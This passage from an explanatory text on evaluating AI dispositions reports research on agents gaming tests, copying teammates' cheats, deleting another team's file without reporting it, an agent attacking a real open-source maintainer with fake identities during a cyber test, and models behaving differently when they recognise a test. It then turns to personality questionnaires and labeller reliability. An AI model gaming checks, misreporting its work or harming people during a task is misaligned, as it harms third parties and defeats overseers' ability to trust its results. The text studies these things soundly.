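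The finding applies only to scenarios like Gray Swan's. The company wrote them to find out whether agents cheat, so they probably offer more chances to do so than everyday work does. If only one real task in 50 had a tempting loophole, a model that took 62.8% of such chances would cheat in about 1.3% of its tasks. Gray Swan also keeps the scenarios private to prevent contamination, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how typical they are.

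The label also covers quite different acts. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. This could be a careless mistake, whereas altering a scoring program is harder to do by accident. A buyer who mainly worries about lost files needs the results for file-deletion scenarios.

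A low cheating rate doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways either. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it deals with harm that depends on context. "Safe" therefore seems too broad to name a single disposition.

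Testing models in different situations can also change their ranking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of five models' cybersecurity skills, counting any action outside the scope of the task or against its explicit rules. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives the rates as 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% to 9.1% for two from Anthropic. These are minimums, because the monitor may have missed some cases. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the four lowest rates all belong to OpenAI models. Most of the models that lead the tracker are newer than the ones AISI tested, so the change may be due to better training rather than to the different tasks. Either way, it is risky to conclude from one table that OpenAI's models cheat less. The two Claude Opus versions on the tracker differ by 10 points,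 which is more than many of the gaps between companies.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

### One model in several situations

Researchers can start the same model afresh hundreds of times and put it in situations that differ by a single sentence, which Mischel couldn't do with schoolchildren. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated usually wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

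Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows below come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw besides the problem | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' code, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
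| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted", and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |

The 94% comes from teams in which the teammates' cheats arose naturally, so a problem that invites cheating could have led both the agent and its teammates to cheat. Vaid dealt with this by planting the cheats. Without a planted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat added, 96% did. The same change took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%.

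An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only when it was working alone would report a cheating rate of 7%, which is correct for that situation but far too low for a team whose records include an accepted cheat. If the model did 5% of its work in such teams and the rest alone, it would cheat about 11% of the time overall. If it did half its work in such teams, it would cheat about 50% of the time. A single rate describes the model only if the evaluator also gives the mix of situations, so the table describes it better than any average of its rows.

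Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even if those runs were independent, a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5% could still produce no cheating in 84 runs. But the model also had a low rate in Gray Swan's very different scenarios, and the two results together are better evidence of a general tendency than another thousand runs of either test would be. The tendency may be limited to this version, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

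Some of the behaviour seems to depend on the conversation more than on the model. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, where they couldn't see any teammate's work, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent with the same weights (the numbers set by training) took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

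Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied a teammate's cheat. One is that they conformed to their group, taking the word "accepted" as permission. The other, simpler explanation is that the teammate's code showed them a method that works. Changing only the label on the cheat changed how many agents copied it, which favours the first explanation. But a third of the agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat, and for agents working alone, an anonymous snippet of cheating code had about the same effect as one from an accepted teammate. Both explanations are probably partly right. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so nobody yet knows whether agents would copy a teammate's false entry in a set of accounts.

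### Following up an incident

Evaluators sometimes start from a single alarming event. In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

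*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Mythos 5's developer, Anthropic, reports such behaviour in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), compared with one of 79 runs for the other models combined. Both figures come from one challenge, which AISI ran with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off, so they don't measure how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary work.

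To find out why Mythos 5 attacked people during a test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulated copies of that test. Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that mistake caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. The researchers therefore changed what the model learned about its target and asked it directly about the limits of the task. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

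These results count against the idea that the model had simply misunderstood. They don't rule it out, because every replay really was a simulation. A model that ignored the statement about a real person and carried on as if nobody could get hurt was right about the replay, though it had been wrong in July. The answers to direct questions are some help here, but a model may treat a question about a situation differently from the situation itself. (What models' answers about themselves can show is a subject of its own.)

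Järviniemi and colleagues judged that the model had invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulated test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This seems right, because a model that decides on poor grounds that nothing is real could do the same in ordinary use, as one did in July.

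A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real harm. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were in a test. Training may have improved them, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

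The size of the possible distortion depends on how often models recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but only when it doesn't recognise the test. Its rate of misbehaviour in the runs where it doesn't recognise the test is 3.5% if it recognises the test in 43% of runs, and 40% if it recognises it in 95%. The 43% comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). It reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. An evaluator needs both to correct a test result, and the best way to get them is to change how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the task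 the same.

AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident differently. Anthropic examined the record of the most serious run in depth and then the other eight, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Reading records shows what a model did and what reasons it wrote down, but only an experiment such as a replay can show what it would have done if one thing had been different. Anthropic sells the model and AISI ran the test that reached real people, so each had some reason to stress the other's part in the incident. XenoSpectrum notes that they nevertheless agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested.

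### Lessons from ape language research

In the 1960s and 1970s several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, as admirers thought, or she may just have signed for the water and then for the bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. But in 1979 he studied films of Nim's lessons and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

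Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on "scheming" by AI models risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. They object that studies often rely on anecdotes, such as one striking transcript out of many, and often lack a control condition, so nobody can tell whether the model would have done the same without the supposed motive. They also object to describing outputs with words such as "pretends" or "wants", which assume what the researchers should be testing.

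The criticism is a useful check on the studies above. Vaid's 94% would mean little without the 4% for agents that saw only honest code. The transcript of the July incident could not show whether a mistaken belief caused the attack, so the replays were worth doing. Even the word "cheating" suggests a guilty mind, though AISI says the behaviour in its own July study doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

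Describing a model in mental terms can lead to useful experiments. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, it should attack less when told the target is real. Replays tested this prediction, and it failed. The claim that Mythos 5 is malicious is harder to defend, because it's less clear what behaviour would count against it.

One clear case proves that a behaviour is possible. Washoe's signs near the swan couldn't prove that apes form new words, because they could be explained another way. But an attempt to put malicious code into a real project is dangerous whatever the explanation. Someone responsible for preventing harm can act without knowing the model's motives, or how often it does this to within a few percentage points. If a precaution costs £1,000 and would prevent a loss of £1 million, it's worth taking as soon as the chance of that loss exceeds 0.1%. One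 bad run would have been reason enough for AISI to stop giving models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, as it has now done.

Before anyone relies on a single case, someone must check that the tester didn't ask for the behaviour and that the grader read the record correctly. Even then, a buyer deciding which of two models is safer, or a developer checking whether the latest version has improved, needs rates, which a single case can't provide. A company that withdrew a model after every worrying transcript might also end up with a worse one that had been tested less thoroughly.

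### What a claim about a disposition should contain

A well-supported claim about a model's dispositions includes the situations it applies to, how often the behaviour occurs in them, and a comparison with other models in the same situations. For example, Vaid's results support this claim: "On programming problems with a faulty test, GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheats when working alone but nearly always does after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat."

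To make a broader claim, a researcher should predict what the model will do in situations that weren't used to form the claim, then test the prediction. Vaid wrote down a predicted range for each hypothesis before running the experiment, but always for programming problems. A researcher could now predict that GPT-5.6 Luna will copy a teammate's accepted false entry in a set of accounts more than half the time, and that Claude Opus 5.5 will do so less than 5% of the time. If both predictions hold, the claim no longer needs to be limited to programming. If they fail, the claim is still true of programming but doesn't extend to accounts.

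Gray Swan publishes its results separately for each environment, so a similar check requires no new runs. It would compare the ranking of the 20 models by their cheating in six of the environments with their ranking in the other five. A high correlation would be good evidence of a tendency to cheat that extends across Gray Swan's scenarios, while a low one would mean that the overall percentage mixes several unrelated habits.

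Suppose the reviewer in the running example finds that all 100 misleading responses came from five prompts, and that in each one the customer had said which answer they were hoping for. The reviewer could then write 40 new prompts, half with a stated hope and half without, and predict that version 2 will mislead mainly in the first half and that two rival models won't. If the prediction is right, the reviewer can report that version 2 tends to mislead customers who say which answer they want, which is more useful to the engineer than "the model is dishonest".

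## Using a model's questionnaire answers as evidence of its character

The reviewer could also ask version 2 whether it tells customers what they want to hear. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure personality in people, and many researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. The most popular ones measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

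A researcher typically sends the model one statement at a time, such as "I feel comfortable around people", and asks for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher repeats this many times and averages the answers for each trait. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the researcher subtracts their answers from 6. A 4 for "I am quiet" counts as a 2 for extraversion.

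*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that people's scores on Big Five questionnaires predict divorce, career success and lifespan. But it also cites a review in which self-reports and behavioural tests of the same quality, such as self-control, correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. We therefore shouldn't expect a personality questionnaire to predict a model's behaviour in a single task very well, even if it works as well for models as for people.

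### Measurement invariance

A person and a model with the same total score have the same level of a trait only if the questionnaire works the same way for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues explain in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that it means respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

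A simple model of one answer shows what can go wrong:

answer = a + λ × trait + error

Here a is the typical answer from a respondent with an average level of the trait, and λ is the loading, or how strongly the answer reflects the trait. Suppose λ is 0.8 for both groups, but a is 3 for people and 3.8 for models because training has made models more inclined to agree. A person one unit above average in extraversion will typically answer 3.8, and so will a model of average extraversion. Their totals would match even though the person is more extraverted. Differences within each group would still be comparable, since an extra 0.8 points means one more unit of the trait in both. If λ also differed between the groups, those differences would not be comparable either.

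Psychologists check for invariance in steps. They first check whether the statements sort into the same traits in both groups, then whether the loadings match, then the values of a, and finally the amount of error. Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer a Big Five questionnaire while imitating 100 invented people, and the answers failed the first step because they did not sort into the five traits. On an index where 0.95 counts as a good fit, the five-trait structure scored between 0.24 and 0.58 for the models. It scored only 0.71 for people's answers to a similar questionnaire, which also falls well short of a good fit. The models tested are now old, but comparing a current model's total with a person's still requires the same check.

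The check also assumes that the respondent has the trait, and it's unclear what counts as the respondent. Researchers sometimes treat a model as one individual and sometimes as a population of individuals they can sample.

### Distorted answers

A respondent who gives 4 on a five-point scale to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" probably has a habit of agreeing. After reversing the second answer, the scores are 4 and 2, and the difference between them measures the habit. Sühr and colleagues found an average difference near zero among a million people, but 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. Contreras (2026) still found a gap of about 0.6 points on extraversion among models available in early 2026, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Reversing half of a scale's statements largely cancels the habit out of the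 total, but if all the statements point the same way, nobody can tell the habit from the trait.

Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. Contreras gives the largest shift in that study as 1.2 standard deviations.

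Training can also affect what a model will say about itself. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models to respond to statements about distress and personal flaws, first as themselves and then as a typical person. The quarter of models with the lowest scores averaged 0.19 out of 1 as themselves but 0.47 as a person. These models could readily give answers that admitted distress or flaws, but mostly didn't give them about themselves. A low neuroticism score may therefore reflect training not to claim distress, which is little evidence of how the model behaves under pressure.

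Wording also affects models' answers more than people's. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reworded two personality tests, and four models' results generally changed more than those of human subjects.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Perhaps models answer badly because the questions are about parts of human life, such as going to parties. They might accurately describe habits they do have, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Contreras tested this with 300 questions about the behaviour of language models. Of these, 240 were statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

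Contreras used half of the runs to find groups of statements whose answers rose and fell together, and the other half to check that the groups held up. This left 100 statements in five scales. Each model also responded five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, which produced 2,500 samples of behaviour. The prompts included a question about when the Roman Empire fell and a request for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. Three language models each graded all the samples except those from their own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the samples, typically giving about 37 ratings per model.

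| Scale | How a high scorer describes itself | Internal consistency | Correlation of self-report with people's ratings | Correlation of people's ratings with model graders' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses unclear requests | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
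| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model graders agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings. Suppose we pick two of the models at random and guess that the one with the higher self-report also got the higher rating from people. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 means we'd be right about 53% of the time. For verbosity, where the correlation was 0.40, we'd be right about 63% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

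Noisy ratings can hide a real connection, because the correlation between two measures normally can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.975 for the self-reports and 0.62 for people's ratings, so the ceiling was √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78. The observed correlation of −0.14 is far below that. For verbosity, the ceiling was only 0.56, so a correlation of 0.40 is quite high.

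Simple counts, which needed no raters, gave similar results. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's responses. It correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.35, with how often the model offered further help.

On responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the model graders (0.53) than with people (0.18). Contreras suggests that training may give models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which they use both to describe themselves and to grade others. The difference was statistically significant only before correcting for tests of the other scales, so it may be due to chance. But the scale would have seemed to work if it had been checked against model graders alone.

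### Why consistent answers weren't enough

The internal consistency in the table is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's statements rise and fall together. It roughly follows the Spearman–Brown formula for averages over many occasions, with statements in place of occasions. With 29 statements, as on the responsiveness scale, an average correlation of just 0.3 between statements gives an alpha of 0.93. Alpha is calculated from the answers alone, not from behaviour, so a model that always describes itself as cautious but never acts cautiously can still give perfectly consistent answers.

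Answers to the statements may also be consistent with one another for the wrong reason. In the published scoring key, agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements lowers the score. One statement is that the model treats instructions as a starting point, and another is that it follows them exactly as stated. These are nearly opposites, yet disagreeing with both raises the score. The other four scales also count all their statements in one direction, so a general tendency to agree or disagree could produce some of the consistency. Contreras acknowledges this risk but found gaps of at most 0.22 points between statements originally written in opposite directions.

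The questionnaire's results were also inconsistent across formats. The scenarios were meant to cover the same habits as the statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### What 25 models can settle

The average correlation is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so these self-reports are at best weak predictors overall. The estimates for individual scales are much less certain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true correlation could be zero or strong. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. The number needed may be higher, because models from the same developer share much of their training and aren't fully independent.

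Testing more models wouldn't help if the prompts gave them little chance to show the behaviour being measured. For example, a question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator gives a model no reason to be guarded. On the four prompts meant to test guardedness, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.35 rather than −0.14. That estimate is based on only a few ratings per model, and its interval (−0.05 to 0.62) includes zero, but it is a good reason to repeat the study with more prompts of that kind.

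Scoring choices can also change the results. An earlier version of the study reversed the scoring of statements according to how Contreras had originally written them, without adjusting for how the models' answers grouped together. Its totals therefore mixed answers that pointed in opposite directions, and it reported a positive correlation for guardedness that disappeared when Contreras corrected the mistake.

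### Broad traits and specific intentions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) had already found a gap between models' self-descriptions and their behavior. The researchers gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, about the share chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

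In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers later asked whether that test had been too hard. Broad traits predict behaviour only weakly in people too, and the models had answered the questionnaires and done the tasks in separate conversations. This time, the researchers asked 11 models about specific behaviours. Before a card game, for example, a model rated a statement about intending to flip cards carefully in that game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

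Each model ran under 54 combinations of settings such as temperature and system prompt. The correlations show whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers from one combination to the next.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence in an answer | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to someone else's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
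| Making stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three behaviours, which a model can plausibly choose, the pooled correlation in the same conversation was about 0.40, within the usual range for people. For Big Five traits, it was at most 0.07. Asking about the specific behaviour therefore helped a great deal, at least while the answers were still in the conversation.

The result for giving in to opinions shows why that condition matters. How much a model gave in after answering the questionnaire was unrelated to how much it gave in without one. The questionnaire had apparently changed the behaviour it was meant to predict, much as an instruction would. The 0.47 is therefore nearly useless to the company in the running example, because its customers won't give the model a questionnaire first.

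The link between models' answers and their behaviour mostly held for honesty when the two were measured in separate conversations. It also mostly held for stereotypes, but in the wrong direction, since models whose answers expressed a firmer intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive link. Asking models to play a character made their answers more stable across conversations, but didn't restore the link for any of the other nine models.

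*The Personality Illusion* still looks right about broad traits. The newer study narrows that conclusion by showing that some models' answers to specific questions predict some behaviours, even in a separate conversation. It compared each model with itself under different settings, while Contreras compared models with each other, so their results don't conflict. A buyer couldn't use even a correlation of 0.53 for honesty within models to judge which of two models is more honest.

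In a follow-up, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four small open models. They added the same pattern to a model's internal activity while it answered questionnaires and while it played games of risk. Patterns made from descriptions of personality changed the answers in 31 of 40 tests and the behaviour in none of 40. Patterns made from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on the answers. The gap between answers and behaviour in these models is therefore unlikely to be caused only by how researchers word their prompts. The results may differ for larger models or for behaviours other than risk-taking.

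### What the answers are good for

Questionnaires are useful for tracking how models describe themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues developed a 48-statement questionnaire for this purpose. When they retested 41 models after eight months, the scores correlated at 0.93 with the originals. They also compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In 62 of the 67, post-training raised scores on a scale of warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could use such a questionnaire to notice that a new version describes itself differently, which matters if users ask it about itself, but a higher score wouldn't show that the new version treats anyone more warmly.

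Answers can also suggest what to test. If version 2 agrees that it avoids contradicting customers, the reviewer has a reason to write prompts in which customers are wrong and say what answer they hope to hear. The reviewer should still write these prompts if version 2 disagrees, because its denial is weak evidence.

Before using a questionnaire to predict behaviour, the company should limit it to one behaviour in one kind of situation and include reworded and opposite versions of its statements. It should then record behaviour in separate conversations and have people rate a sample of them. The company needs to know whether the answers track behaviour across many models if it is choosing between models, or across version 2's own settings if it is predicting when version 2 will misbehave.

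A small gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour isn't enough to make the answers good evidence of its character. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) scores both from 1 to 5 and averages the squared differences over the Big Five traits. People had a gap of 0.445, and a small Qwen model had a gap of only 0.189. But the Qwen model scored near the middle of the scale on everything, and a model that scores 3 for every answer and every action would have a gap of zero. The company should therefore also check that higher answers go with higher behaviour scores.

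As with TruthfulQA, these checks require measuring the behaviour itself, so the questionnaire saves work only if the company keeps using it, for instance as a quick check on each new version. The company would need to repeat the comparison with behaviour after any major retraining, which could change a model's answers without changing its behaviour.

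## Estimating a labeller's reliability from agreement with others

The manager in the running example wants to know which of the five labellers does careful work. Nobody has an answer key for the 1,000 responses, so the manager compares each labeller with the other four. Researchers do the same with better statistics. They take marks that people gave to describe responses and measure how well each person's marks agree with everyone else's.

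Suppose five labellers, A to E, check ten responses and mark the misleading ones. Responses 1 to 3 contain false statements. Responses 4 to 6 are true but leave out something the customer needed, such as a drug's main side effect. Responses 7 to 10 are fine. A and D mark only the three false responses. B overlooks response 3, and C also marks response 7 by accident. E makes no slips but thinks omissions mislead people too, so E marks the first six.

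| Labeller | Marked misleading | Average kappa | Dawid–Skene | MACE | CrowdTruth (first pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

All four methods put E last, below the two people who made mistakes.

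### How the four scores work

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct agreement for chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is how often two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree if each kept their own number of marks but placed them at random. A and E agree on 7 of the 10 responses. A marks 30% of them and E marks 60%, so by chance they would agree 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46%, of the time. Their kappa is 0.24/0.54, or 0.44. This is the highest kappa possible when one person marks 30% and the other 60%, so it falls short of 1 only because E marks more than A. E's average kappa with all four colleagues is 0.35.

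Kappa measures agreement between labellers without assuming which answer is correct. A manager who takes a labeller's low average kappa as a sign of poor work is assuming that the other labellers are right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true state. Their model assumes that each item has one correct answer, which the labels reveal imperfectly. It estimates the answers and the labellers' error rates in turn:

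1. Guess the answers, for example by taking the majority's verdict on each response.
2. Work out each labeller's error rates as if the guess were correct.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each response is misleading.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, let π be the share of responses that are misleading. Let M be the probability of the marks on a response if it is misleading, and N their probability if it isn't. Then

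P(misleading) = πM / (πM + (1 − π)N)

To get M, the model multiplies the labellers' separate probabilities together, which assumes that their errors are independent.

In the example, the majority marks only responses 1 to 3 as misleading. Measured against that guess, E correctly marks all three but also marks three of the other seven, a false-positive rate of 43%. The score in the table averages how often a labeller is right on each kind of response, so E gets (1 + 4/7)/2, or 0.79. A and D match the guess exactly, so the model gives them error rates of zero and the estimates never change. A larger set of responses would give less extreme numbers.

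MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a similar model designed with spammers in mind. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were worried about online workers who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. MACE assumes that a labeller gives the correct answer with probability θ, called competence, and otherwise picks a label out of personal habit. If a share ζ of those habitual labels are "misleading", then

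true-positive rate = θ + (1 − θ)ζ

false-positive rate = (1 − θ)ζ

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that, with two possible labels, competence equals Youden's J, the measure used above for AI graders. E's competence is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, and ζ is 1. MACE therefore models E as someone who gives the correct answer 57% of the time and otherwise clicks "misleading" regardless of the response. The model cannot represent a person who reads every response but has a different idea of what misleads people.

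CrowdTruth scores each worker by multiplying two measures of agreement, one with the other workers individually and one with their combined labels. For E, these are 0.65 and 0.69 before any weighting, which gives a score of 0.45. The method then gives less weight to disputed items and low-scoring workers, and recalculates until the scores settle.

CrowdTruth allows for ambiguous items with no single correct answer. But because it measures ambiguity from the labels, it gives little protection to a lone dissenter like E, as with the one worker against 19. *CrowdTruth 2.0* is designed to stop poor workers from making clear items look ambiguous. This also works against a careful dissenter, because once E has a low score, E's marks count for less as evidence that responses 4 to 6 are debatable.

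### Changing the other labellers

Now suppose F and G replace A and D. They share E's view of omissions and also mark responses 1 to 6. B, C and E keep their marks.

| Score | E before | E after | B before | B after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| MACE | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
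| CrowdTruth (first pass) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

E moves from last place to joint first even though none of E's marks change. These scores measure how closely a person agrees with a particular panel, so "E is 79% reliable" is incomplete in the same way as "the model misleads 10% of the time".

Collecting more marks from the original panel wouldn't help E. Suppose we use a large batch to estimate true-positive rates of 90% and false-positive rates of 10% for A, B, C and D, and rates of 95% and 40% for E. If 30% of responses are misleading and only E marks a certain response, the chance that E is right is about 1 in 6,400 under the Dawid–Skene model. The chance is so small because the model treats the other four judgements as independent evidence. If all four labellers pass the response because they ignore omissions, their judgements are closer to one piece of evidence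 than four.

### Labellers with harder responses

A labeller who receives harder work will also disagree with others more. Suppose two equally good labellers each match the majority on 95% of easy responses and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the first labeller's responses are easy but only 20% of the second's are, the first will match the majority 90% of the time and the second 75%. A manager who saw only these overall rates would think the second labeller was worse.

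The Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty, so it doesn't solve this problem. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use a version of the model and argue that it treats people with many ambiguous items fairly, because it estimates the answers at the same time as the labellers' reliability. That seems too generous, because when the model gives two answers equal probability, a labeller gets half credit for choosing either, and people who see many such items end up with lower scores.

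A many-facet Rasch model handles the problem more directly. The equation for hateful comments in *Rating the Raters* is one. For the company's yes-or-no question it reduces to

log (P / (1 − P)) = θ − α

where P is the chance that a labeller marks a response, θ is how misleading the response is and α is how high the labeller sets the bar. (θ has nothing to do with MACE's competence here.)

The model can compare labellers only if their assignments overlap. Suppose one labeller marks 30% of batch 1 as misleading and another marks 10% of batch 2. Batch 1 may be worse, or the first labeller may call responses misleading more readily. Both explanations fit the data equally well, because adding the same number to θ for every response in batch 1 and to that labeller's α leaves every predicted probability unchanged. If a third person marks both batches and finds 20% misleading in each, the batches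 are probably about equal and the two labellers differ. Having every labeller mark a small shared set of responses would also make this comparison possible.

The model also treats E's marks differently. E marked everything that A and D marked and more, as expected from someone with a lower threshold for marking a response down. C's mark on response 7 is the odd one, because even E didn't mark that response. With enough responses, the model would classify E as strict and C as a little erratic. But it still assumes that everyone is judging the same quality, so if E alone had been marking responses down for a patronising tone, E's marks would look erratic too.

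### Filters tested on known spammers

To test these scores, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for datasets in which somebody had already identified the spammers. Only two of the 22 candidates were usable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated the safety of 350 items from conversations with AI. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, about their jobs. Both contain judgements or opinions on which honest people differ.

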